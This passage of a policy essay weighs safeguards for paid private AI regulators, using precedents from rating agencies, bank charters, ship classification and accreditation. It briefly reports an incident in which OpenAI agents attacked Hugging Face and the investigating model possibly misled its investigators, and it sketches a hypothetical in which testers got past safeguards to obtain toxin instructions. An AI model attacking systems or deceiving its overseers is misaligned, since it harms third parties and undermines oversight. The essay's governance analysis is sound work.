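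S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings in industries where Fitch gained market share. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine after the researchers adjusted for each company's finances and fixed characteristics. The effect was strongest for companies with a lot of debt, which had the most to gain from a good rating.

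The ratings also became less informative. In industries where Fitch's share was low, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high. Becker and Milbourn checked whether companies in the high-share industries had become harder to judge, but ordinary accounting figures predicted default as well as before.

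Companies could not have achieved this by avoiding a strict agency, because S&P and Moody's rated almost every public corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn think the explanation is that competition reduced the profits the two agencies could expect in future, which gave them less reason to protect their reputations.

The claim that a new competitor lowers everyone's standards is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence that agencies favored large clients is more secure because it does not depend on Fitch's growth.

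Ratings of governments suggest that the effect of competition depends on which agency gains business and how strictly the agencies are regulated. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient. Tougher regulation weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

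### S&P entered insurance ratings by being stricter

In another market, S&P was the newcomer, and it raised standards. For decades, A.M. Best had been almost the only agency rating the financial strength of American insurers. Its reputation suffered after a liability insurance crisis in the mid-1980s and natural disasters that bankrupted many insurers. S&P began to compete in the late 1980s. It fully rated only 25 property and liability insurers in 1992, but more than 250 by the end of the 1990s.

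*Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) estimated each insurer's chance of failing within a year from its published accounts. From 1989 to 1998, insurers that bought an S&P rating were on average 56% less likely to fail than insurers rated by A.M. Best, yet the two agencies' average ratings were about the same. When both agencies rated the same insurer, they agreed in 57.7% of cases, while S&P gave the lower rating in 38.3% and the higher one in 4.0%.

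An insurer that is safer than its current rating suggests has reason to pay for a stricter second opinion. If one A.M. Best grade covered insurers whose yearly chance of failure ranged from 0.1% to 0.9%, customers who knew only the grade might assume 0.5% for all of them. The safest insurer in the group would gain from a second rating that the weakest could not get. A lenient second rating would be worthless to it, because the weak insurers could get one too.

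That strategy works only if customers care about the difference. Companies that buy insurance usually require the insurer to have a high rating, and brokers often refuse to recommend an insurer that A.M. Best rates below A−. Doherty and colleagues expected less demand for a second rating among insurers that sold mainly to households, because state guarantee funds protect those customers if an insurer fails.

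A.M. Best responded to S&P's entry by revealing more, for example by splitting its A+ grade into A++ and A+ in 1992. Private raters that depend on fees can even be stricter than public officials. *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?* (Basten and Kartasheva, 2025) found that A.M. Best assessed insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more strictly than American regulators did in their capital standards, and that it prompted insurers to manage the risk better.

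Insurers generally bought S&P's rating in addition to A.M. Best's, so S&P had to offer something new. Fitch had more to gain from resembling the established agencies, because bond issuers and investment rules could treat its ratings as equivalent. A compulsory AI licence would put regulators in Fitch's position, since approval from any of them would satisfy the law. Like the safest insurers, a developer with unusually good safeguards might still buy a second, stricter certificate to distinguish itself, provided its customers understood the difference.

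### A rival paid by someone else

A competitor that does not depend on the companies it rates can also improve other agencies' ratings, because an inflated rating is more embarrassing when another agency has published a more accurate one. Egan-Jones entered the market as an agency paid by investors. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information.

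Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found S&P stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, even though investors pay Egan-Jones for its ratings. They found Fitch less strict than either. Investors also have a stake in the ratings, since a high rating benefits those who own a bond and a low one benefits those who have bet against it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes at least three instances in which information about a client's position reached Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst of Egan-Jones.

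Changing who pays also doesn't guarantee enough staff. *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that Egan-Jones issued over 3,200 ratings of private deals in 2025 with about 25 analysts. That is about 128 ratings per analyst, or one every two working days. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reports that ratings in this fast-growing market systematically understate risk.

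For AI, the closest equivalent would be a public institute or independently funded laboratory that tested some of the same models as the private regulators and published its findings. Like the back-checkers in Gujarat, it could test only a sample and still give every regulator a reason to be careful.

### Too few developers to spread the risk

The obvious way to limit a large client's influence is to cap its share of a regulator's revenue. The European Union's 2014 audit regulation has a similar rule for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. If one such client supplies more than 15% of an auditor's revenue for three years in a row, the auditor must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee. If the share stays above 15%, the committee may let the auditor continue for at most two more years.

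Under a strict 15% cap, a regulator would need at least seven clients that paid equal fees, because six would each supply 16.7%. Three regulators would need 21 clients if each client hired only one of them. Eleven would be enough if each client hired two, and seven if each hired all three.

The frontier has fewer companies than that. Suppose a law covers five developers, roughly the number of American companies that train the most capable models. The table shows how much three regulators would depend on their clients if every client paid the same fee and the clients were divided as evenly as possible.

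| Regulators each developer hires | Clients needed to meet a 15% cap | Largest client's share with only five developers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 21 | 100% |
| Two | 11 | 33% |
| Three | 7 | 20% |

If five developers paid equal fees, even a single regulator that served all of them would get 20% of its revenue from each. Dividing the work among several regulators couldn't lower that share, so a regulator would need other income. If each developer paid $10 million, a regulator that served all five would need another $16.7 million from other sources to bring each developer's share down to 15%. A regulator that served only one of them would need $56.7 million.

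Fees are unlikely to be equal, which makes the cap harder to meet. If the largest developer paid $30 million, its regulator would need total revenue of $200 million, with the rest coming from, for example, 34 smaller clients paying $5 million each. A law that covers only developers above a certain size would leave out many of those smaller clients.

The international expansion that Hadfield and Clark hope for would help regulators cover fixed costs, but it would do less to reduce their dependence on large clients. The largest developers sell the same models almost everywhere, so a regulator that opened offices in ten countries might mostly collect more money from the same five clients.

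Work for other industries would reduce a developer's share more effectively. A large accounting or engineering firm could test frontier models and keep each developer's share well below 15%. But the team doing the testing might still get all its work from one developer, and its manager's pay and promotion could depend on keeping that client. An authority should therefore apply the cap to the team or business unit as well as the whole firm.

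A new regulator could not meet a strict cap on the share of its revenue that comes from one client, because its first client supplies all of it. The authority could allow a few years to comply and, in the meantime, watch regulators that depend on one client more closely. If it enforced a tight cap with only five developers in the market, the regulators might merge into one, which would be hard to replace if it performed badly.

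### Developers control what evaluators need

AI evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. A rating agency can judge a listed company from its published accounts, but nobody outside an AI developer can test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. The developer can provide the model late, provide an earlier version, limit the number of questions or forbid publication, so even an evaluator that receives no fee has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

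In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, depended on OpenAI's support to investigate how OpenAI's own agents had come to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for running its models. It took six days instead of the planned two.

The investigators needed the credits because there was far too much material for people to read. They used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to go through more than 70,000 messages exchanged among about 1,200 agents. A version of the same model had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them or misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

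Nothing in this account suggests that METR was lenient with OpenAI, and without the free credits there might have been no investigation. But an evaluator that cannot afford a $400,000 inquiry can investigate only the incidents a developer will pay for. Using another company's model to read the messages would have avoided one conflict of interest, but it would have required cash and OpenAI's permission to show its internal records to a competitor.

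Developers can influence what the public learns even after granting evaluators access. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's November 2026 assessment of the company. A developer may have good reason to do this, since technical details can help competitors or criminals, but readers then have to take part of the evaluator's reasoning on trust. A law could require the evaluator to give the licensing authority the full report and let the authority, rather than the developer, decide which redactions are needed to protect the developer's secrets.

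### Which protections would work with few clients

Requiring each developer to hire several regulators reduces the damage that any one client can do by leaving, but the effect on safety depends on how many of those regulators must approve a model. If three regulators each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault, and their mistakes are unrelated, the faulty model has a 49% chance of approval when the developer needs only one regulator's consent and a 0.8% chance when it needs all three.

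Requiring all three regulators to agree also blocks more safe models and makes the developer pay three sets of fees. If each regulator wrongly rejects a safe model 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of the three will reject it 27% of the time. In practice their mistakes would be related, because regulators that use the same tests tend to miss the same faults. A second regulator with a different method may therefore be more useful than a third that repeats the first one's work. An authority could require two approvals only for the most dangerous capabilities and settle disagreements itself.

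Bolton and colleagues' analysis of rating agencies suggests two further rules. The first is that issuers pay in advance, whatever the rating turns out to be, as New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the three main agencies in 2008. In the model, this removes the reason to inflate a rating, but issuers can still hide a bad one, so the second rule is that agencies disclose every rating they produce. An agency that already has its money may put less effort into the work, so Bolton and colleagues also want government to oversee the agencies' methods.

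The authority should receive every report that an AI developer commissions on a model's dangers, including drafts the developer rejected. Advance payment would need to cover more than one test, because a regulator paid in full for this year's model may still worry about losing next year's contract. A fixed term of several years, which the developer could not end without the authority's consent, would protect the regulator better.

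A pooled fund goes further, because no developer can then withhold a regulator's income. The fund should pay for computing power as well as salaries. If it covered only salaries, a regulator might have the staff to investigate an incident but still have to ask the developer for $400,000 of computing credits. The law could instead require each developer to contribute a set amount of computing power each year, which regulators could use without telling the developer what they were looking for. The amount would have to rise as models took more computing power to test, since what was enough for a thorough test one year might not be enough for a superficial one the next.

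Even a well-funded regulator can't get access if a developer refuses it. With so few clients, guaranteed access is probably the most valuable protection, because it doesn't require a large market. A licence or statute could require the developer to provide the version it intends to release, and could specify how many weeks the regulator has for testing and which internal records it may read. A developer that failed to provide this access on time would have to delay the release. Otherwise it could offer two days of testing before a launch and blame the regulator for being slow.

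Europe has a form of this power, since a third of the members of the EU's scientific panel on AI can ask the European Commission to demand documents from a developer. The experts therefore do not have to rely on the developer's goodwill. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* suggests that professional bodies for evaluators consider contracts that give the bodies access to client information when they check members' work. The same clause would help a licensing authority discover whether an evaluator had quietly accepted less access than it needed.

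Limits on job moves are harder to set. Few people can test frontier models well, and many of them could earn more at a developer. If a regulator made its employees wait two years before joining any AI company, some of the best candidates would never take the job. A narrower rule would bar employees for a year from joining a developer whose models they had recently judged, but let them join its competitors. Anyone who began talking to a client about a job would have to stop working on that client's models immediately.

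When a client hires an evaluator, the authority could also review the evaluator's last year of work for that client. American law already requires rating agencies to do something similar when an analyst leaves for a company the analyst rated. A review cannot prevent favoritism, but it can correct an unjustified approval while the model is still in use. The rules should also cover evaluators who recently left a developer, since they may hold its shares and be asked to judge a former colleague's work.

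## Setting the rules for changing regulator

Developers need a way to leave a private regulator that is slow, expensive or incompetent. Hadfield and Clark want them to be able to switch "with relative ease" and suggest rules to lower the cost of switching, because a regulator that could lose clients has a reason to keep investing in better methods. But even a regulator with secure funding and guaranteed access has little power if a developer can replace it as soon as it objects to a model.

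Suppose a regulator orders an eight-week delay to a model that would earn $15 million a week, and changing regulator costs the developer $10 million in fees and staff time. The delay would cost $120 million, so switching is worthwhile if the chance that the new regulator drops the order is more than one in twelve. A government could make switching more expensive, but it would have to raise the cost to $120 million to deter a developer that was sure the new regulator would drop the order. That would also make it harder for developers to leave bad regulators. A better approach is to keep switching cheap and prevent the new regulator from dropping the order.

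### Countrywide's move to the Office of Thrift Supervision

An American commercial bank chooses its regulators by choosing a charter, which is its licence to operate. With a national charter, it answers to a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). With a state charter, it answers to the state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Until 2011, a mortgage lender could instead become a savings bank, or thrift, under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The OCC, the OTS and most state departments funded themselves with fees from the banks they oversaw.

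Countrywide Financial, then the biggest American mortgage lender, announced in November 2006 that it wanted to leave the OCC and the Federal Reserve for the OTS. It said it wanted to work with one regulator instead of two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006). The change took effect the following March. National Mortgage News reported that Angelo Mozilo, the chief executive, said it would align supervision with the company's "strategic objectives".

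The official commission on the financial crisis later described other motives, summarized in *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013). The OCC had been looking more closely at Countrywide's property appraisals, and the Federal Reserve had criticized a type of mortgage that let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow. Countrywide could have wanted both less paperwork and less scrutiny.

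The OTS had reasons to welcome Countrywide. A Washington Post investigation cited by UPI (2008) described the agency as competing with other regulators for the largest firms, and ProPublica noted that the OTS called the banks it oversaw "customers". By November 2008, the government had seized IndyMac, Washington Mutual and Downey Savings, three of the largest institutions under the OTS. Countrywide avoided seizure because Bank of America bought it. These failures don't prove that competition for clients made the OTS lax, because thrifts specialized in mortgages and a housing crash would have hurt them under any regulator.

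The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* claims that the OTS and the OCC avoided actions that might have driven banks to another charter. The center is an advocacy group and was writing while Congress considered a new consumer agency, so it had a reason to fault the existing regulators. But a large bank's departure could reduce a regulator's income significantly. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen 2005) reports that the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget when Chase Manhattan chose a state charter after a merger in 1995. When Chase's successor returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue.

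Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and divided its work among the remaining federal regulators. This removed one option for banks that wanted lighter supervision, but they could still choose between national and state charters.

### Switching looked beneficial before the crisis

Most banks that change regulator probably do so for reasons other than escaping their current one. Rosen counted 2,298 changes of federal regulator between 1977 and 2003, and about a third of them followed mergers, which often force two banks with different regulators to settle on one. Managers gave reasons such as lower compliance costs, easier expansion into other states and new powers. In 1990, for example, Chase Manhattan changed the regulator of its Delaware bank so that it could sell insurance.

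Rosen also suggests that some examiners want a "quiet life". They prefer simple banks that are easy to assess, and may obstruct a sensible new product because Congress would blame them if it failed but nobody would praise them if it succeeded. Being able to change regulator protects a bank from such examiners. An AI regulator might be similarly overcautious, since the public would hear about a disaster it had allowed but not about a useful model it had delayed.

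If banks switched regulators mainly to take risks that their old ones would have stopped, more of them should have failed afterwards. Rosen left out mergers and compared each bank's results before and after a switch with those of similar banks that did not switch. For switches from 1992 onward, annual return on assets rose by 0.21 percentage points, or about a fifth, between the year before the switch and five years after it. Earlier switches made little difference to returns.

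Rosen then used banks' accounts at the time of the switch to predict how many would fail within five years. For switches between 1992 and 2001, now including those that followed mergers, the predicted failure rate was 0.30% and the actual rate was 0.17%. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. Rosen concluded that competition between regulators had been beneficial in this period.

Some of the evidence is unfavorable. Banks that switched regulator after 1991 failed more often than other banks whose accounts were similar to theirs after the switch. Rosen argues that switching had made these banks more profitable, so the test compared them with unusually healthy banks. But the banks that switched had also reduced the shareholders' money that protects a bank against losses. Few banks of any kind failed in those years, so a regulator that let banks take hidden risks could have looked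 harmless until the next crisis.

### Banks got better ratings after they moved

*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) covers examinations from 1993 to 2012, a period that includes the crisis, at banks with assets between $20 million and $500 million. Examiners rate each bank from 1, the best, to 5. Banks rated 1 or 2 count as sound, while a 3 brings more frequent examinations, often higher fees and possibly enforcement. Among national banks rated 3, about two-thirds of those that switched to a state charter got a better rating at their next examination, compared with a third of those that stayed. Among state banks rated 3, the figures were half and a third.

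Adjusted for banks' finances, a typical national bank's chance of a rating of 3 or worse fell from 12% to 5% if it switched to a state charter. A typical state bank's chance fell from 13% to 4% if it switched to a national charter. Some of this difference could be due to selection. Regulators are supposed to turn away unsound applicants, so the banks that were allowed to switch may have been sounder than their accounts suggested.

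To deal with this, Rezende used the difference between the fees that a bank of a given size would pay under each charter, which encourages some banks to switch for reasons unrelated to their soundness. This method produced an even larger effect, with the chance of a poor rating falling almost to zero for switches in both directions. However, Rezende found that the increase in the effect came mostly from the mathematical form of the model rather than the information in the fees, so the smaller estimates seem a safer guide.

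Bank failures support the view that the new ratings were too generous. Among banks with the top rating at the end of 2006, those that had switched charters in the previous four years were about three times as likely to fail by 2012 as those that had not. Among banks rated 2, switchers were about 50% more likely to fail. Rezende cautions that switching did not necessarily cause the failures, but a good rating from a new regulator was evidently a less reliable sign that a bank was sound than the same rating from an old one.

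Rezende describes three banks, all of which failed in 2009, that show different ways a change of regulator can weaken supervision. One of them, Colonial Bank, left the OCC for a state charter in 2008 while the OCC was preparing to downgrade it. This was Colonial's third change of regulator since 1997, and the OCC believed that its examiners' findings had prompted the move. A rule that applied only to completed findings would have come too late to prevent it.

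Vineyard Bank moved in the other direction, to the OCC, in 2006, and the OCC rated it 2 when it applied. An OCC official later said that the agency had not known about some of the steps Vineyard's previous regulators had taken to address its problems, and would have rated it differently if it had. A bank can therefore benefit from switching even when the new regulator is not lenient, because that regulator may not have the bank's full record.

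OCC examiners found "significant weaknesses" at Silverton Bank before the OCC accepted it in 2007, but they kept its rating of 2. They did not fully examine the bank until June 2008, 17 months after its last full examination, although the rules allowed at most 12. They then downgraded it to a 5. Changing regulator can give a client more time even if the new regulator eventually proves strict.

### The same bank under two examiners

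Even Rezende's methods cannot fully separate the effect of a new regulator from the reasons a bank chose it. Agarwal and colleagues studied examinations in which the bank could not choose its regulator. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have alternated at many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both use the same rating scale.

Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades at these banks and 69% of the more serious ones, to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal decisions. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital when a federal examiner was in charge.

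Banks failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, and more of the banks there could not repay the government aid they had received during the crisis. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks, unlike the credit analysts who inflated future employers' ratings. State examiners seem to have been reluctant to hurt the local economy, and they had fewer staff and less money than federal examiners.

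Private AI regulators could likewise differ in strictness because one has fewer engineers or worries more about holding back the industry, even if none is trying to win clients. Developers would soon learn which regulators were more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' decisions about which states to enter or relocate to were related to how lenient each state's examiners were compared with federal ones.

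An authority could make regulators take turns instead of letting developers choose, but evidence from banking suggests that a lenient regulator would undo some of a strict one's work. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks were supervised more leniently when examiners alternated than they would have been with the tougher examiner present every time. Taking turns would work better if a regulator could not cancel its predecessor's orders without new evidence.

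### What American banking law now forbids

In 2009 the council that coordinates American bank supervisors issued a statement on changes of charter. As Rezende describes it, a regulator should reject a bank that is under a serious enforcement action. It should consult the FDIC and the Federal Reserve before accepting a bank that its current supervisors have rated, or plan to rate, 3 or worse. A bank that moves keeps its existing rating. If everyone had followed these principles earlier, banks rated 3 would seldom have switched and would almost never have gained an upgrade by doing so.

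Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act turned part of this guidance into law. It begins by barring a national bank from taking a state charter while it is under a cease-and-desist order, another formal enforcement order or a memorandum of understanding (a written agreement to correct a problem) with the OCC over a "significant supervisory matter". It also bars the OCC from accepting a state bank that is under such an order or agreement with its state or federal supervisor, or under a final enforcement action by a state attorney general. A similar ban covers federal thrifts.

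As an exception, the federal agency that would oversee the bank after the move can send the regulator that issued the order written notice and a plan to fix the problem. The old regulator has 30 days to object to the move or the plan. If it doesn't, the bank may move, and the new regulator must carry out the plan. A bank that faces an attorney general's enforcement action must also comply with the terms of that action.

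Under the last part, a bank that applies to convert must send a copy of its application to both its current and its prospective federal regulator. The current regulator must then tell the prospective regulator about any proceeding that it expects to lead to an order or memorandum soon, and give it access to the files on the matter. In 2012 the agencies issued joint guidance on how they would apply the section, and the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* (2012) made clear that it covers even the smallest state banks that the Federal Reserve supervises.

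The best feature of section 612 is that it lets the regulator that found the problem object to the move, since that regulator has no new fees to gain from it. Its weakness is that a poor rating does not trigger the ban, and an ongoing investigation triggers only the duty to share information. A bank in Colonial's position, facing a downgrade but not yet an order, could still apply to leave. The 2009 statement covers that case, but it is guidance rather than statute.

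Banks have kept switching since the financial crisis, and according to the Richmond Fed, most of the changes have been by small banks that gave up national charters for state ones. It quotes Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor, who attributes the appeal of state charters to "more customized treatment" and to state regulators who are more likely to answer the phone. That may be better service or the leniency that Agarwal and colleagues measured, and Section 612 doesn't distinguish between them. It stops a bank from switching to escape a particular order but lets it look for a gentler supervisor at any other time. Rezende's data end in 2012, too early to show whether the restrictions made ratings after a switch more accurate.

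### Ships take their overdue repairs with them

Shipping has a closer equivalent to a private AI regulator. A merchant ship needs safety certificates from the country whose flag it flies. Many governments authorize private classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and Bureau Veritas, to inspect ships and issue these certificates on their behalf. The societies also write technical rules for hulls and machinery. The shipowner chooses and pays a society that the flag country has approved.

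A shipowner whose classification society demanded expensive steel repairs could try another society in the hope of a less demanding surveyor, a practice the industry calls class hopping. The International Association of Classification Societies, whose members cover more than 90% of the world's cargo tonnage, responded with common rules for transfers. A 2009 European Union regulation imposes similar duties on the societies that the EU recognizes.

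Under the EU regulation, the old society must promptly give the new one the ship's complete history, including overdue inspections, overdue repairs and any limits on how the ship may operate. The new society can issue certificates only after the owner has completed the overdue work to the old society's specification. It must also tell the old society when and where the owner did the work. Societies must take special precautions with ships that are at least 15 years old.

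These rules let an owner leave at almost any time, but not avoid a repair by leaving. Under the association's rules, work that is not yet due moves with the ship and keeps its deadline. A shipowner with a slow or rude surveyor can therefore get a new one without first fixing every minor defect. Section 612 is stricter, since it normally prevents the bank from changing regulator until the problem is resolved.

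A complete file doesn't reveal a defect that nobody recorded. The oil tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled roughly 20,000 tonnes of oil. The ship had moved from Bureau Veritas to an Italian society, RINA, the year before, and French courts later convicted RINA over its part in the disaster. The new inspector of an old ship, or of an AI model with dangerous capabilities, needs to examine it afresh as well as read the previous examination.

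Port inspectors provide a further check. Ships have to enter ports to earn money, and governments can inspect foreign ships there and detain unsafe ones. Port authorities in Europe and Canada coordinate this work under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. They publish a performance list of classification societies, based on how often inspectors have detained ships over the previous three years for faults the society should have dealt with.

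Inspectors use a society's position on the list, along with the flag country's record, the ship's age and type, and the operating company's history, to decide how often to board a ship. The lowest-risk ships can go two or three years between routine inspections, while the highest-risk ones face one about every six months. An owner who moves to a badly performing society may therefore lose more time in port, even if the owner's customers don't know about the list.

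This rewards a strict regulator's clients without requiring customers to judge certificates, which solves part of the problem that AI buyers face. A list for AI would be harder to compile, because a private AI regulator might have two clients, whereas inspectors may see hundreds of ships from one society. Even without one, a licensing authority could test a developer's models more often after the developer changes regulator, and return to the normal schedule once the new regulator's findings have held up.

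### Colleges have to give a reason

American students can use federal grants and loans only at colleges accredited by an agency that the US Department of Education recognizes. Accreditors are private and get most of their income from fees paid by the colleges they review. Federal law requires a college that wants to change accreditor to send the department all the material from its earlier accreditation and to show "reasonable cause" for the change.

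Under regulations that took effect in 2020, a college generally lacks reasonable cause to change accreditor if, in the previous 24 months, its accreditor withdrew its accreditation for cause, put it on probation or imposed a similar sanction. The two-year period makes it harder for a college to promise improvements, get the sanction lifted and then leave before the accreditor checks whether it kept its promise.

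The department can make an exception if the accreditor denied the college a fair procedure, applied its standards inconsistently or failed to respect the college's mission, such as a religious one. An AI scheme needs a similar exception, because a ban on leaving gives power to biased or incompetent regulators as well as good ones.

A 2022 Florida law required the state's public colleges and universities to seek a new accreditor after their next main review. Critics saw the law as retaliation because the schools' accreditor had recently raised questions about political interference at state universities. Supporters argued that accreditors needed competition.

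Compulsory rotation gives an accreditor less reason to please a college, because it will lose that client anyway. But if the college picks the successor, every accreditor still has a reason to seem agreeable to future clients. In Gujarat, for example, a three-year limit on audit firms did not keep their reports honest while the plants chose the firms. Rotation is more useful when someone other than the client selects the next overseer.

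Federal policy on colleges switching accreditors has changed with the administration. In 2022, the Department of Education issued guidance saying it would ask whether colleges were trying to avoid scrutiny or sanctions. In May 2025, the department replaced this with a faster process, in which a request counts as approved if the department does not respond within 30 days. It also accepted compliance with a state law as a reason to switch. The following month, Florida and university systems in five other southern states announced plans to create their own accreditor.

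The words "reasonable cause" stayed in the statute throughout. An AI law that relied on a similar phrase could lead to careful review under one government and almost automatic approval under the next. The legislature would do better to write into the statute that a company can't change regulator while a serious finding against it is open, and leave only the other cases to the authority's judgment.

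### A switching rule for AI developers

A private regulator's power comes partly from its contract with the developer, so ending the contract might also end all the regulator's orders unless the law says otherwise. The statute should therefore attach orders to the developer and the model, so that the orders survive a change of regulator. The rest of a switching rule can combine rules governments have tried with banks, ships and colleges.

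| Part of the rule | What it would require | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer tells the authority and both regulators 30 days before it moves | Banks copy their applications to both federal regulators |
| Stated reasons | The developer explains the move in writing and is liable for false statements | Colleges show reasonable cause |
| File transfer | The old regulator sends its findings, evidence and unfinished inquiries within ten days | Classification societies pass on the ship's history |
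| Open findings | The developer cannot move while a serious finding is unresolved | Section 612 for banks |
| Old orders | Existing orders and deadlines bind the developer until the old regulator or the authority closes them | Overdue ship repairs |
| Consent | The authority must approve the move, and examines it closely if a serious finding was open in the past 24 months | The two-year period for colleges |

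The rule depends heavily on how it defines a serious finding. If the definition covers only final orders, a developer can leave while its regulator is still writing one, as Colonial did before its downgrade. If it covers every criticism, a regulator about to lose a client can keep it by raising a minor complaint. A workable definition would cover findings that, if correct, would require the developer to delay, restrict or withdraw a model. A provisional finding could also block a move, but it should lapse after 30 days unless the regulator gives the authority evidence for it.

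The authority will learn little from one developer's stated reason for changing regulator. Countrywide's wish for one regulator instead of two was a respectable reason, and the authority should expect AI developers to have equally good ones. Reasons are more useful when compared with the file and with other moves. If four developers leave a regulator and all complain of delays, the regulator is probably slow. If all four leave shortly before a test of dangerous capabilities, the authority should look at that test and at the regulator they moved to.

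Transferring files raises a problem that mostly doesn't arise in shipping, because a regulator may have spent millions of dollars inventing a way to attack AI models and won't want to give the method to a competitor. The old regulator could send the new one its results and the evidence behind them, and give the method only to the authority. The authority could then repeat the attack itself or have an independent laboratory do so. The developer should also have to tell the new regulator about earlier refusals, as European law requires of medical device makers.

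Even if it receives the old regulator's file, the new regulator should test the developer's most capable model within three months, or before its next major release if that comes first. Until then, the old regulator's conclusions should stand. These rules would prevent the kind of delay that helped Silverton and the unearned upgrades that many other banks received.

Developers also need protection from bad regulators. A developer that believes a finding is wrong should be able to ask the authority for a second test without changing regulator. It could then get a new opinion on its current model without also getting a new regulator for the next one. A developer with no serious findings in the past two years should get consent to switch within the 30-day notice period unless the authority gives a reason to refuse. This need not be much slower than in banking, where Rosen reports that changing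 federal regulator typically took 15 to 30 days.

The ban on moving must not apply when a regulator closes or loses its licence. Otherwise, the authority could not revoke a bad regulator's licence without leaving some developers unable to move to another regulator. The authority should assign each affected developer a temporary regulator and take over the open findings itself. The same rule could apply where the authority assigns all regulators, except that the developer would request reassignment instead of giving notice.

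### A developer told to delay a release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on March 1. On February 1, its private regulator, Alder, reports that testers got around the model's safeguards in 6 of 200 attempts and obtained instructions for making a toxin. Alder orders the developer to hold the model until it has fixed the problem, which should take until April 26. As before, the delay would cost $120 million. Another regulator, Birch, offers a review in two weeks.

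Without a switching rule, the developer ends its contract with Alder on February 3 and signs with Birch. Birch runs its standard automated tests, which do not include the method Alder's testers used. The model passes on February 17 and goes on sale on March 1. Birch missed the fault Alder had found because it was looking for different faults and nobody had told it about that one, not because it was corrupt or deliberately lenient.

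Under the proposed rule, the developer has to notify the authority and both regulators, Alder and Birch. Its reasons are that Alder is slow and that Alder's testers used an unrealistic method. Alder sends over its file by February 13. The order remains in force, and the developer cannot change regulator while the finding is open. But it can ask for a second test, and when it does, the authority assigns a third regulator, Cedar, to repeat Alder's six successful attacks by February 26. The developer pays Cedar's fee whatever the result.

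If Cedar gets usable instructions from the same attacks, the order stands. The developer fixes the model, Alder tests it again, and the release goes ahead on April 26. The developer may then apply to move to Birch. The authority would look closely at the request because of the recent finding, and Birch would have to include Alder's attack in its own tests. The developer could still benefit from Birch's faster service on later models, but not on this one.

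Cedar might instead find that all six sets of instructions had errors that made them useless. The authority could then lift the order on February 26, in time for the planned release. The developer would have a good reason to leave Alder, and the authority would know that Alder needs to check its results more carefully. Without the right to a second test, Alder's mistake would have cost the developer $120 million.

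Cedar's result could also be unclear, perhaps because experts disagree about whether the instructions would work. The law should specify in advance that the order stays in place in that case. A delay that reduced the chance of a $50 billion disaster by 1 in 400 would prevent $125 million in expected harm, slightly more than it cost the developer. But the authority should set a date for a final decision, because otherwise a regulator could use uncertainty to block a model indefinitely.

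The rule works less well if the developer leaves earlier. Suppose it hears from a former Alder employee that the tests will be difficult, and gives notice in December. There is no finding yet, so the authority has little reason to refuse the change. If Alder saw warning signs in the previous model, Birch will learn about them from the file. If Alder saw none, the developer may manage to replace a thorough test with a superficial one, and the authority could discover this only by checking Birch's work.

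The rule also would not help if the developer never applied to leave. A developer that supplies half of Alder's income might get the delay cut from eight weeks to two by mentioning, before the final report, that it is reviewing next year's contract. The authority would find out only if it received Alder's drafts as well as the final report.

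## Supervising the private regulators

Rules on switching can't stop a private regulator from quietly softening its findings to keep a client, so the licensing authority also has to check regulators' work. Without those checks, licensing can't maintain quality in the way Hadfield and Clark expect it to. The authority has to test regulators before licensing them, repeat some of their work afterwards, compare their results and withdraw licences from those that fall short.

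### Testing regulators with planted faults

The authority could test whether each applicant would find a dangerous fault by giving it several AI models, some with faults deliberately added, and counting how many faults it finds. An applicant's written procedures and staff list are weak evidence of this ability. The test should include sound models too, because otherwise an applicant could pass by calling every model faulty.

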